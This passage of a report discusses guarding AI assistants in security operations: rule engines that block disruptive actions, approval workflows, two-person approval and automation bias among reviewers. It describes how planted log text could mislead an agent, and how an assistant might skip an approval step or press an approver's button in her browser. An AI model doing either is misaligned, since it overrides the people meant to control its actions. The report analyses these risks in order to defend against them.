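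Addington also allows emergency rules during an incident, but each has an expiry time and is reviewed afterwards. This treats a change to the rules like an emergency change to a server. The expiry time matters because a temporary exception that lets an agent isolate finance servers is easy to forget once the incident is over.

### Testing Agent-Lock

Addington tested Agent-Lock on 50 synthetic incidents, running each one five times. Twenty contained clear threats, 15 contained unusual but harmless activity, 10 contained planted instructions, and five contained forged logs that implicated internal machines. The agent was GPT-4, a model from 2023.

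| Measure | Runs | No guard | Format check only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action on a clear threat | 100 | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Violation on harmless activity | 75 | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Violation on planted or forged logs | 75 | 22% | 18% | 0% |

A violation is a destructive or incorrect action that the agent carried out. Agent-Lock prevented all violations but lowered the share of correct actions by four percentage points. The format check alone had little effect. Agent-Lock added 54 milliseconds on average, compared with the 2 to 5 seconds the model took to answer.

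The figures for clear threats are possible with 100 runs, but the violation rates aren't possible with 75. A rate of 14% would mean 10.5 violations, and 22% would mean 16.5. Rounding doesn't explain this, because 10 violations would be 13% and 11 would be 15%. The 10% and 18% in the middle column have the same problem.

Another result is hard to reconcile with the table. When Addington switched off the check on the source of the evidence, 8 of the 10 planted instructions succeeded. That would make the failure rate across the 15 planted or forged cases at least 53%, far higher than the 22% for an agent with no guard.

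Both problems would disappear if Addington had divided the violations by all 250 runs instead of the 75 relevant ones. The 14% would then stand for 35 violations and the 22% for 55, so the unguarded agent would have failed in 47% of the harmless cases and 73% of the planted or forged ones. This is a guess, and the paper's own definition of the measure suggests dividing by 75. Until somebody resolves this, the exact rates without the guard deserve little weight.

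The zeros don't depend on the denominator, but they come from a small test. If all 150 runs were independent, a true violation rate of 2% would produce no violations about one time in twenty. But the runs repeat only 30 cases, and if the five runs of a case tend to end the same way, a true rate near 10% would produce no violations about as often. Addington also wrote both the rules and the cases, so the test can't show how well the rules work in incidents that Addington didn't foresee.

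Addington built the incidents by wrapping network records from Bot-IoT, a public collection of attack traffic, in artificial log entries. The test measured only the checks on single proposals, not budgets or reachability, which deal with sequences of actions.

### What the proof covers

Addington also offers a proof that an attacker who manipulates one log entry can't make the agent disrupt a Tier-0 asset. The manipulated entry may change what the agent proposes, but Agent-Lock blocks every disruptive action aimed at a Tier-0 asset, and it takes the Tier-0 label from the asset records, which the attacker can't change.

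The proof would also hold for a thousand manipulated log entries, because the Tier-0 rule never reads the logs. Its weak point is that it assumes the labels are correct. Agent-Lock copies them from the CMDB once an hour and may cache them for another hour, so a correction can take almost two hours to take effect. Copying more often wouldn't have helped with PAY-DB-02, whose CMDB entry had been wrong for weeks. The proof also assumes that an action has only the side effects that Agent-Lock predicts, so it doesn't cover the Hyper-V case unless the map is complete.

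A fixed ban has a drawback when a Tier-0 asset is compromised. An intruder who controls a domain controller can create accounts and get into almost any machine in the company, so isolating it may be right even though nobody can sign in afterwards. Addington leaves that decision to people, which seems correct, since either choice could do great harm. But the BLOCK verdict returns an error to the agent without paging anyone, so the SOC may not find the blocked proposal until somebody reads the log. A simple addition would be to page an analyst whenever Agent-Lock blocks a Tier-0 action backed by strong evidence.

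### Other ways of setting the limits

Agent-Lock ranks assets. Other designs rank the action, its predicted impact or the threat, and they reach different results for the same server.

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) ranks actions by whether they can be reversed. Its system gathers information without approval and takes reversible steps, such as quarantining a mailbox, after another AI component has checked the evidence. An analyst must always approve disconnecting a computer, because the paper classes that as irreversible. This contradicts the vendors' manuals, which include a release command, but releasing a computer does not undo the interruption of a payroll job. The rule would protect PAY-DB-02 even if its CMDB entry were wrong, but it would be slower than a standard change because an analyst would also have to approve disconnecting every laptop.

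The paper isn't consistent about the middle group. In other passages, Vallabhaneni and colleagues require human approval for every change to the infrastructure, so a team copying the design would have to choose between the two versions. Their headline figure is 6.3 seconds for a cycle that includes human approval, but the measurement stops when the recommendation appears on the analyst's screen. They measured detection and speed in their experiments but report no error rates for the approval groups.

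Under one of their rules, the software can't deliver a verdict on an incident until it has evidence from at least two distinct sources. For the payroll server, that would mean the firewall's record of the connection as well as the EDR alert. The rule would be worth adding to any of these systems.

Roy and Singh's AgentSOC sends response plans with a high predicted business impact to an analyst and lets those with a lower one continue automatically, at first only as a dry run that changes nothing. This can distinguish a busy server from an idle one, which a fixed tier can't. But the prototype's scores came from simple estimates, and if an estimate was too low, a plan affecting the payroll server would continue automatically.

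*CyberLLM* (Petrovic, Jeddou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for cars whose tiers, from "none" to "hard", set the strength of the response. A separate guard checks each step before it runs. If the guard refuses a step, the system raises the tier by at least one level and plans again. In a SOC, that would be the wrong reaction to a change freeze. If the freeze stopped an assistant from isolating PAY-DB-02, the assistant would propose something more drastic, although the refusal had nothing to do with the strength of the response. The guard would check the new plan too, but the duty manager would see a worse proposal than the one the freeze had stopped. Petrovic and colleagues tested how well the system finds flaws in source code, but not how it responds to them.

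## How an approval step works, and what it must be tied to

When the change rules return ESCALATE, software has to wait to isolate PAY-DB-02 until a person decides. A playbook can do this with a step that pauses the run, shows someone a question and continues once they answer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reports some form of approval before an action in 15 of the 21 agent products examined. The products differ in who can answer, how long the question stays open and what the answer permits.

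### Elastic's isolation workflow

Elastic's *Human-in-the-loop workflows* includes a complete sample for isolating a computer. Elastic calls a playbook a workflow, and an alert starts this one:

1. It opens a case named after the computer in the alert.
2. It searches the logs for entries with that computer's name.
3. A language model labels the results "confirmed compromise", "likely benign" or "needs review" and writes a rationale.
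4. The workflow pauses and shows a reviewer the computer's name, the label, the rationale and the question "Isolate this host?"
5. The reviewer answers yes or no in a short form and can add notes.
6. If the answer was yes, the workflow sends the isolation request to the EDR product, with the notes as the reason.
7. It adds a comment to the case with the decision, the notes and who responded.

The "if" in step 6 is easy to forget. Elastic also offers a simpler pause with two buttons. Elastic's *waitForApproval* explains that pressing "Decline" doesn't stop the workflow. The pause finishes successfully with the value "false", and the next step runs unless its author made it depend on that value. Without the "if", the workflow would isolate PAY-DB-02 whichever button the duty manager pressed.

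The sample's form shows the reviewer the model's rationale but none of the log entries behind it. If planted text in the logs had misled the model, the reviewer would see only the resulting rationale. The two-button version omits the rationale as well.

The comment in step 7 can also be wrong, because it lists the server as "isolated" whenever the reviewer approves, without checking the EDR product's reply. If PAY-DB-02 was offline, the isolation order could still be pending.

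### How long the question stays open

The default waiting time depends on the version, as a preview edition of Elastic's *Human-in-the-loop workflows* sets out.

| Version | Type of pause | Default limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.4 | Form | None | The workflow waits until someone answers, unless its author limited the whole run |
| 9.5 and later, and the serverless cloud service | Form | 72 hours | The step fails |
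| 9.5 and later, and the serverless cloud service | Two buttons (preview) | 24 hours | The step fails |

These defaults are far too long for an attack in progress. By Saturday evening, an intruder who was on PAY-DB-02 at 02:10 could have moved to ten other machines, and a maintenance script would have finished hours earlier. Authors can set a shorter limit, and Elastic's *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages*, a walkthrough with a simulated repair, sets 30 minutes. But that limit covers the whole run, so a reviewer who approves in the 29th minute leaves one minute to carry out the action and check that it worked. In version 9.5, authors can set a separate limit for the pause.

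A reviewer can answer in Elastic's web console, through its API or through a link in Slack. Each pause has a single-use token, so Elastic accepts only the first response. That prevents two people from triggering the action twice, but it also lets the quickest reviewer decide. Suppose the question about PAY-DB-02 goes to a shared channel. A colleague who knows nothing about payroll approves at 02:14, and the on-call engineer declines at 02:15 because a job is writing to the database. Elastic rejects the engineer's response, and the isolation request has probably already gone out.

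### Approval by link

With a Slack link, the reviewer doesn't have to sign in to Elastic. That is convenient on a phone at night, but Elastic warns customers not to use these links for workflows that are destructive, affect production or are hard to reverse. The warning covers isolating a payroll server, which is destructive and affects production.

Elastic's *Resume a workflow execution from an external link* describes a link that contains the run ID, the step ID, a token and the answer, such as `approved=true`. Nothing in the link identifies a person, so anyone who has it can answer, including someone who received it in a forwarded message. An intruder who could read the company's chat might use the link for declining to reject the isolation of the server he was on.

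Opening the approval link sends the answer. Some mail and chat programs open links automatically to build a preview or look for malware. Elastic's description of the link doesn't mention a second click to confirm, so such a program might approve an isolation. The link to a form is safer in this respect because opening the form doesn't resume the workflow, according to Elastic's *Get the external input form for a paused workflow execution*.

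External links are on by default, and an administrator has to change two settings to turn them off. The sample in Elastic's *waitForApproval* sends approval links for a host isolation to Slack, just below a warning against doing so.

Version 9.5 has a field, `respondedBy`, for the person who answered. When someone answers through a link, the request contains no name to put there, and Elastic's descriptions of the field don't cover this case. A team could find out what the field then contains by running a harmless test workflow. Even a name there wouldn't prove that this person had answered, because people can answer through the link without signing in.

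Version 9.4 doesn't have the field. Elastic's walkthrough for that version has a sample message that begins "Approved by" and continues with whatever the reviewer typed in the notes, so the message might name the wrong person or no one at all.

Other vendors use links too. New Relic's *Human-in-the-loop workflows* describes sending a link by Teams, Slack or email and waiting for the answer. Splunk's *Require user input using the Prompt block* advises against using large groups or open channels for prompts that need no sign-in. n8n's *Approvals*, the manual for another automation product, says n8n can't tell who clicked a link button, and the output contains only the decision and the time.

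n8n's alternative, still in preview, takes the click inside Slack. The software verifies that the message came from Slack, checks the person against a list of approvers and records their name and email address. If the administrator leaves the list empty, everyone who can see the message can approve. This arrangement is a clear improvement, although it makes the approval only as secure as the approver's Slack account.

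The API route raises a different problem because a program could use it to submit an approval. Elastic's *Resume a workflow execution* requires a privilege for executing workflows and accepts an API key, which is a credential for programs. It lists no check that the answer comes from a person, or from someone other than whoever started the workflow. The sample request sends `approved: true` with the comment "Approved by analyst". An assistant with such a key could send the same request, so it must not have access to one.

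### What the approval must be tied to

Elastic's walkthrough recommends tying an approval to the evidence, the proposed action, the person who decided, a deadline and the outcome. A SOC benefits from separating the action from its target and parameters, and from requiring someone other than the requester to approve it.

| The approval is tied to | What can happen to PAY-DB-02 without this |
|---|---|
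| The exact action | The duty manager agrees to "contain the server", and the assistant chooses a remote wipe |
| The target | An approval for two laptops takes the payroll server offline |
| The parameters | She approves an isolation that leaves a few applications connected, and the executor sends "Full" |
| The evidence she saw | She approves because of one alert, the assistant replaces it with another, and nobody can check what persuaded her |
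| An expiry | The command runs on Monday, when the intruder has gone |
| An authenticated person | Somebody with a forwarded link approves |
| A person other than the requester | The analyst asks for the isolation and approves it herself |

Software can tie the proposal's contents to the approval with a hash, a short value calculated from a text that changes if even one character of the text does. The proposal store calculates the hash from the exact version the duty manager sees and saves it with her approval. Before acting, the executor calculates the hash again and does not proceed if the two differ. If an attacker changed the target from a test laptop to PAY-DB-02 after she approved, the executor would stop.

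A hash protects only what the proposal states explicitly. Suppose the assistant proposes isolating "all computers in incident 88". At 02:20 the duty manager reads the proposal and sees two laptops on the incident's list. At 02:25 the EDR software adds PAY-DB-02 to the incident, and at 02:26 she approves. The hash still matches because the proposal's text hasn't changed, so the executor looks up the list and isolates all three computers on it. To prevent this, the proposal must list the device IDs, and the executor must act on that list without looking up a new one.

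### A server rebuilt in the meantime

In Elastic's sample, the target can't change in this way because the workflow takes the name from the original alert for both the question and the command. But the workflow has only a name to identify the target, and it doesn't recheck anything after the pause.

Suppose nobody answers the approval request on Saturday. On Sunday, technicians remove the compromised server and rebuild PAY-DB-02 from a clean backup under the same name. The sample keeps the request open for 72 hours, so it is still there on Monday at nine, when somebody clearing old requests approves it and the workflow isolates the clean server.

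A device ID would probably have prevented this, since EDR products often give a newly installed machine a new one. But restoring a full copy of the old disk may bring back the old ID, so the executor should also check that the alert is still open and that nobody has reinstalled the machine since. An expiry of half an hour would have been enough in this case.

The expiry has to apply to the command as well as to the approver's click. A command to an offline computer can stay pending for days, so the executor should send commands only to computers that are online, and cancel pending ones if the EDR product allows it. An approval should also work only once. Otherwise, if the engineer released PAY-DB-02 at 02:35, a faulty program could use the same approval to isolate it again before 02:40.

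### What the duty manager sees

Elastic recommends that a request begin with the decision, followed by the evidence, the target and parameters, the expected effect and what happens if the reviewer does nothing. For the payroll server, it might look like this:

```
Isolate PAY-DB-02 from the network?

Evidence:    EDR alert 4471, database service started a shell
             Firewall log 02:07, connection to unfamiliar address
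Target:      PAY-DB-02, payroll database, one server
Action:      Full isolation
Effect:      Payroll stops until someone releases the server
Not known:   Whether a payroll job is running
No decision: Server stays connected, request ends at 02:40
```

The software should copy the alert and the firewall entry from their sources, so that a false statement by the model can't replace them. The "Not known" line, an addition to Elastic's list, gives the duty manager a reason to phone the engineer, which a confident summary might not. The next section covers whether people under pressure read such requests properly.

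The approver also needs to see who asked for the isolation. Suppose an analyst types "isolate it" and the assistant files the proposal under its own name. The system would then list the assistant as the requester, so a rule against approving one's own request would not stop the analyst from approving this one. She could isolate the payroll server without a second person's involvement. To prevent this, the proposal has to record the analyst as the requester whenever a message from her led to it.

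### Why the executor decides whether to ask

A team might give its assistant two tools, `request_approval` and `isolate_host`, and instruct it to always call `request_approval` first. Like a freeze written into the prompt, this instruction can't stop the model from calling `isolate_host` directly. The model might do so, for instance, if planted text claims that somebody has already approved the action.

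Consent given in the chat is unreliable too. If the assistant writes "I can isolate PAY-DB-02" and the analyst types "ok", she may mean only that she has read the message. The approval should come from a signed-in page that the assistant can't write to.

The model can also make the decision in a workflow that looks well controlled. Elastic's *waitForInput* describes a condition that an author can attach to the form. If the condition is false, the workflow continues without a pause. In the isolation sample, skipping the form would also prevent the isolation step from running, because that step needs a "yes" from the form. But an author might skip the form whenever the model's label is "confirmed compromise" and let that label trigger the isolation as well. A planted log entry that produced the label would then trigger the isolation without human review.

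Adding another model as a judge helps less than it may seem. Wang and colleagues call the problem circular, because text that misleads one model may also mislead the model that checks it. A second model can still be useful, but it should only be able to require an extra approval, for instance when a laptop's case looks odd, and never to waive one.

The executor can check the freeze rule against records that don't come from a model, so it requires a valid approval to isolate PAY-DB-02 regardless of the urgency or confidence stated in the proposal. Elastic's walkthrough divides the work similarly, with the agent recommending an action and the workflow controlling the pause.

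Teams will want to drop some approvals over time, and Elastic's advice on this is inconsistent. Elastic suggests requiring approval for a new workflow's first few runs, then fully automating it once the team trusts it. The walkthrough warns against removing approval after a handful of successful runs and recommends measuring how often reviewers declined, how often the action worked and how often somebody had to reverse it. The walkthrough's advice is better, because ten successful isolations of office laptops are almost no evidence of how isolating a payroll database would go. The decision to drop an approval belongs to the change team that approved the rules.

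### Reaching somebody at 02:10

The right approver may be asleep, and a chat message won't wake her, so a SOC needs an alert that rings her phone. The software should look up who is on call at that moment, since a name stored in the workflow will be wrong as soon as the rota changes. A SOC also needs a list of paused requests, because without one, according to the walkthrough, they can become a backlog that nobody sees. Elastic's console keeps paused workflows in its history, and a separate inbox for them is in preview but off by default.

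For PAY-DB-02, asking the engineer before the duty manager gives her the facts she needs and avoids a race between their answers. The software could follow a timetable like this one:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:12 | The software pages the on-call engineer and asks what is running on PAY-DB-02. It also tells the duty manager that a request is coming |
| 02:17 | It calls the engineer again |
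| 02:22 | If he hasn't answered, the duty manager may decide without him |
| 02:30 | If she hasn't answered either, it calls her deputy |
| 02:40 | The request expires |

No action should run automatically because an approval request went unanswered, and Elastic gives the same advice. Silence usually means that the approver is asleep or the page didn't arrive, and neither is consent. But if the software only closes the request, the intruder may still be on the server. At 02:40, the software should alert the analyst and the next person in the chain, then collect fresh evidence for a new request.

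In the meantime, the SOC can also take the smaller step of blocking the one outside address as a standard change. This cuts the connection that triggered the alarm and leaves the payroll job running, although the intruder may have another way in.

Some payroll managers might rather lose a pay run than leave an intruder on the server for an hour. They can write a rule beforehand that allows the server to be isolated under conditions such as two independent pieces of evidence and no answer after four calls. The isolation would then rest on a decision by someone with authority.

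### Two-person approval in Microsoft Intune

Intune's feature for this is called Multi Admin Approval. Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* explains how it would work for a remote wipe:

1. An administrator orders the wipe and writes a justification. Intune holds the order.
2. A different administrator, from a group of approvers, reads the request and approves or rejects it.
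3. After an approval, the first administrator returns to the request and selects "Complete". Only then does Intune send the wipe.

Nobody can approve their own request, not even a Global Administrator, the role with the widest rights in a Microsoft environment. A request expires if nobody acts on it within three days.

The last step gives the first administrator a chance to notice that the situation has changed since the request, for example because an employee has found a laptop reported as lost. It also requires two people to each act at the right moment, which suits a wipe better than an urgent isolation.

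Intune sends no notification when a request arrives, so Microsoft advises administrators to contact approvers directly. One administrator complained about this on the company's forum, Microsoft Tech Community (2026), and added that no approval policy covered Autopilot resets, which could do as much damage in bulk as wipes. A Microsoft employee replied on 23 March that the company was looking into notifications.

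Approvers have to belong to a security group. If an administrator chooses another kind of group, Intune fails to recognise its members and gives no warning. A team should test the feature with a harmless request before depending on it.

### The Stryker wipe, March 2026

On 11 March 2026, attackers disrupted the Microsoft environment of Stryker, an American medical technology maker. According to TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack*, researchers at Cisco Talos thought the attackers had probably got into Intune's management console and used its ordinary wipe function. None of the accounts cited here reports any use of AI, but the damage apparently came from a legitimate command that an AI assistant with the same rights could also send.

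Mishcon de Reya's *Stryker taken down by Iran-linked wiper attack* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that employees in several countries lost the contents of managed computers and phones overnight, including personal phones they had enrolled for work. Stryker acknowledged disruption to order processing, manufacturing and shipping. TechTarget quotes the company as saying that no ransomware was involved, that the attack was confined to its internal Microsoft environment and that its products remained safe to use.

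The number of wiped devices is disputed. Handala, the Iran-linked group that claimed the attack, says it wiped more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices. Mishcon de Reya first attributes this figure to the group and later repeats it as fact. Stryker's quoted statements give no number, and an attacker has an obvious reason to exaggerate, so the figure shouldn't be treated as established.

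A week later, CISA (2026) published an alert to which Microsoft and Stryker had contributed. CISA urged organisations to give each administrator only the rights needed for daily work, to require sign-in methods that resist phishing, and to turn on Multi Admin Approval for high-impact actions such as wiping devices. It said the same principles apply to other endpoint management software. Microsoft, quoted by TechTarget, advised requiring a second approval for wipes, script deployment and changes to Intune roles. Including scripts makes sense because a script can delete files without a wipe command.

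Mishcon de Reya argues that a second approval would have significantly constrained the attackers. That is plausible, but it depends on which accounts the attackers controlled, and the published reports don't establish this.

### An attacker with two accounts

McMurry (2026), in *CISA Got It Partially Right. Here's What They Missed*, a post for the security company ThreatHunter.ai, calls Intune's approval control a speed bump. He argues that an attacker with Global Administrator rights can create a second account, make it an approver and use it to approve their own wipe request within minutes. An attacker who has stolen two existing administrators' accounts wouldn't need to create one, because Intune checks that two accounts took part but not that they belong to different people.

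Microsoft Intune partly addresses this objection because it can also require approval for changes to its roles and to the approval policies themselves. An attacker who tried to give a new group the approver's role would then need an existing approver's consent.

This protection seems to have a gap. Approvers are members of a security group, and Microsoft's list of protected changes includes changes to which groups hold a role, but not changes to a group's membership. An attacker who could add an account to the approvers' group in the company's directory might therefore pass the check without changing any role in Intune.

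The second approval is only as secure as the accounts that can grant it. McMurry recommends that nobody hold Global Administrator rights permanently. Administrators would activate them for a limited time and sign in again with a hardware key, which an attacker with only a stolen browser session couldn't do. He also proposes automatically ending an account's sessions after it orders five wipes within 15 minutes. This would stop a slow series of wipes, but if an attacker ordered thousands at once, many would go out before the sessions ended. Limiting the number of devices per request would also help.

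McMurry goes too far when he claims that the cut-off would have mattered on 11 March but the second approval would not. He doesn't show that he knew which accounts the attackers had or how Stryker had set up Intune. Even in his example, the attacker has to create an account and change its rights first, and each step gives the SOC something to detect.

The objection is weaker when the assistant has simply made a mistake or followed planted text, because it can't approve anything with only its own credential. But if the assistant can operate a browser in which the duty manager is signed in, it could press the approval button itself, and the system would record an approval in her name that she never gave.

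## What human review catches and what waiting for it costs

An approval record can show that the duty manager pressed "Approve" for PAY-DB-02, but not that she read the request. Reviewers tend to stop reading requests after dozens of similar ones, which is known as approval fatigue. Even when they do read a request, automation bias can lead them to accept the machine's suggestion too readily.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI models that audit software, summarises research on automation bias and distinguishes two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by approving the isolation of a healthy payroll server. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem the machine didn't flag, such as an intruder left out of the assistant's summary.

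### Approval fatigue in a coding tool

The most detailed figures on approval fatigue come from programming, not security operations. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, can ask its user before it runs a command or changes a file. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97%.

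An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands that a coding assistant proposes are harmless and should be approved. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, and Anthropic suggests this is because they examine plans more closely. That may be so, but people also reject safe plans when they would prefer a different design. Users' settings are better evidence of how much they review. About 62% have at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

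Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An AI classifier that automatically checks each command blocked 89% of the same commands.

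The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so programmers protecting their own systems might do better. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, so the fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect which testers had long sessions. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it published these results to explain why Claude Code would stop asking for approval by default.

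The classifier wouldn't be a safe replacement for the duty manager either. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions Claude had attempted in real sessions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly counted something the user had typed as consent. Its instructions do tell it to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order, which would have helped the analyst who typed "can you stop it?". In both posts, Anthropic still advises careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

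Whether these figures apply to a SOC depends on who approves the actions. A duty manager who gets two isolation requests a month is unlikely to tire of reviewing them, but an analyst who confirms blocked addresses and quarantined files all night is in much the same position as the testers. Wang and colleagues compare users of coding agents to "OK-button machines" and to people who click through more than 90% of their browser's security warnings without reading them.

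### Automation bias among security analysts

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a trial of a Microsoft AI agent that sorts suspicious emails. Bono works for Microsoft. The participants, 167 professional security analysts from outside the company, each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. The analysts were randomly assigned to three groups: 52 worked without the agent, 56 saw its verdicts and short explanations, and 59 got the emails in the agent's order but saw no verdicts.

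The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted two wrong verdicts in each queue. One malicious email was labelled "not malicious" and one harmless email was labelled "malicious", each with a plausible explanation. The table shows how often the analysts then misjudged these emails.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts wrong, with the agent | Analysts wrong, without it |
|---|---|---|
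| "Not malicious", and wrong | 46% | 17% |
| "Malicious", and wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", and right | 14% | 35% |
| "Malicious", and right | 12% | 18% |

When the agent wrongly assured analysts that an email was harmless, the share of attacks they missed nearly tripled. Their trust in the agent helped when it correctly judged an email harmless, because they then raised far fewer false alarms.

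Bono concludes that analysts don't rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts, because the difference between 54% and 48% isn't statistically significant. The trial is too small to support that conclusion. Judging by the group sizes, the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of about 13 percentage points to a rise of about 25. Whatever the agent's influence, the analysts who used it accepted more than half of its false alarms, the kind of error that would disconnect a healthy payroll server. The pay scheme may have encouraged them, because correctly identifying a malicious email earned four points, while correctly identifying a harmless one earned one.

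The trial is also a reason to be wary of the assistant's reassuring answers. An attacker who plants text to make the assistant describe PAY-DB-02 as healthy would exploit the effect that Bono measured most clearly. The duty manager would receive no request, so only the analyst could catch the mistake.

Part of the analysts' pay depended on speed, and they spent about two minutes on each email. (The paper labels its times as seconds, but the figures are consistent only if read as minutes.) Bono didn't vary the time allowed, so we can't tell from the trial how much worse people review under pressure, such as at 02:10 when an intruder may be on the server.

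### Analysts at work

In a working SOC, analysts adopted an assistant's text far more readily than its judgement. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studied six analysts at a large university who used a read-only assistant on 108 live tickets. The assistant gathered evidence and drafted a report, which the analysts could keep, change or discard.

The analysts reused at least part of the draft on 98 tickets but kept the assistant's verdict on only 72. On 34 tickets, they deleted the assistant's recommended action and filed the report with no action, but they never added a stronger action.

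Some of these decisions depended on knowledge the assistant couldn't look up. It labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from a tool that opens a private tunnel to a computer through the internet company Cloudflare. The tunnels look suspicious in a log, but students on a university network routinely use them. The payroll engineer supplies the same kind of knowledge when he says that a backup was planned.

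Nobody checked independently whether the analysts were right, so some of the 34 deletions may have been mistakes. Filing a report with no action is also less work than following one up. The SOC's managers gave only experienced analysts access to the assistant, and newcomers might defer to it more. The analysts also chose which tickets to try it on. On 26 tickets, they removed the statement of uncertainty from the assistant's draft, which made the filed report look more certain.

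Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). Most rejected language models for detecting and analysing incidents but valued them for routine writing. They worried that colleagues who relied on a model would miss attacks, the error that rose most in Bono's trial. Interviews can't establish how often such misses happen.

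Studies outside security show that human reviewers catch some of an AI's mistakes and accept others. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of legal review, people relied on some wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and correct recommendations helped them more than wrong ones hurt. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants adopted an AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Yet the wrong suggestions didn't make them less accurate than people working without help, probably because they would have got many of those questions wrong anyway.

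### How fast intruders move

Breakout time is the period between an intruder's first access and the move to a second machine. CrowdStrike (2026) puts the 2025 average for criminal intrusions at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds. It calls the average 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) describes one intrusion in which the attacker began copying data out within four minutes.

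These figures all come from one company, which sells fast detection and response. The average may also cover a wide range, from intruders who move in seconds to others who take hours.

Suppose an intruder reached PAY-DB-02 at 02:07, when the firewall logged the unfamiliar connection. At the average speed, he would reach a second machine 29 minutes later, at 02:36, four minutes before the approval request expires. A duty manager who decides at 02:22 would be in time. If the intruder needed only 27 seconds, her decision would come too late, and so would an automatic isolation that took 128 seconds, as Microsoft's did at QNET.

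### Acting first and undoing later

Microsoft's automatic attack disruption, the system that acted at QNET, acts before people review its decision, so they can shorten an unnecessary outage but not prevent it. That may be good enough for an office laptop, whose user loses an hour at most if somebody checks promptly. On PAY-DB-02, the payroll job would have failed before anybody looked.

Microsoft excludes servers from automatic isolation, which fits this difference, but the exclusion protects only the server's connection. Attack disruption also disables accounts. If it disabled the account that the payroll job signs in with, the job could fail even though the server was still on the network.

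### When review pays

Whether to wait for a reviewer depends partly on cost. The calculation below compares asking first with isolating at once. **All the values are invented**, and an organisation would have to replace them with its own estimates.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the host is compromised | 0.9 |
| q | Share of wrong isolations that the reviewer stops | 0.7 |
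| r | Share of right isolations that the reviewer refuses | 0.05 |
| C | Cost of isolating a healthy host | $200,000 for the server, $500 for a laptop |
| L(t) | Loss while a compromised host stays connected during a wait of length t | $5,000 |
| N | Net loss after a wrong refusal | $200,000 |
| h | Cost of the review itself | $50 |

If the host is healthy, review saves C whenever the reviewer stops the isolation. If the host is compromised, review only does harm. An approval comes late and costs L(t), and a refusal leaves the intruder in place and costs N. The organisation pays h either way. Review therefore pays when

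(1 − p)qC > p[(1 − r)L(t) + rN] + h

For the server, the left side is 0.1 × 0.7 × $200,000 = $14,000. The right side is 0.9 × (0.95 × $5,000 + 0.05 × $200,000) + $50 = $13,325. Review is worth its cost, but by only $675.

For the laptop, the left side is 0.1 × 0.7 × $500 = $35, so review doesn't pay. An intruder on a laptop would probably do less damage than one on a payroll server, so the right side is too high. Lowering it wouldn't change the answer, because the review alone costs $50, which is more than $35.

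The result for the server is fragile, as a few changes show.

| Change to the server case | Saved by review | Cost of review | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $14,000 | $13,325 | Yes |
| q falls to 0.5 | $10,000 | $13,325 | No |
| L(t) doubles to $10,000 | $14,000 | $17,600 | No |
| r falls to 0.02 | $14,000 | $8,060 | Yes |
| q = 0.46 and r = 0.12, as in the phishing trial | $9,200 | $25,610 | No |

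With the original values, the reviewer has to stop at least 67% of wrong isolations for review to be worthwhile. The analysts in Bono's trial stopped 46% of the agent's false alarms and rejected 12% of its correct alarms. They were judging emails and couldn't phone anybody who knew more, so their rates don't apply directly to isolating a payroll server, but they are a reason not to assume that a reviewer will stop 70% of wrong isolations.

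In this example, wrong refusals account for $9,000 of the $13,325 cost and waiting accounts for $4,275. A SOC that only pushes its duty managers to answer faster would address the smaller cost and might cause more wrong refusals.

The chance of a real compromise, p, matters just as much. If p were 0.99, the precision that Microsoft claims for its automatic containment, reviewing the server would save $1,400 and cost about $14,650. That would favour isolating PAY-DB-02 automatically, but Microsoft's figure describes its containment actions in general. The chance may be much lower for one payroll server at the end of a quarter, when a planned backup can look like data theft.

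The formula also omits a benefit of review. It counts only the reviewer's yes or no, but calling the payroll engineer helps even when the server really is compromised, because he can stop the job cleanly before the server is isolated. Suppose that this saves $20,000, another invented figure. That would add 0.9 × 0.95 × $20,000 = $17,100 to the value of review, making it worthwhile even with q at 0.5. So for PAY-DB-02, the case for asking first depends less on catching the assistant's mistakes than on reaching someone who can make a correct isolation less damaging.

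If nobody answers, the SOC has to choose between isolating the server and leaving it connected. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, give a formula for a related choice, whether to investigate an alert or close it. They recommend investigating when the probability of an attack is at least

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

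If a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is about 9%. Chowdhury and Tanvir demonstrated this arithmetic on recorded network traffic without human analysts, so their test doesn't show how people would use it.

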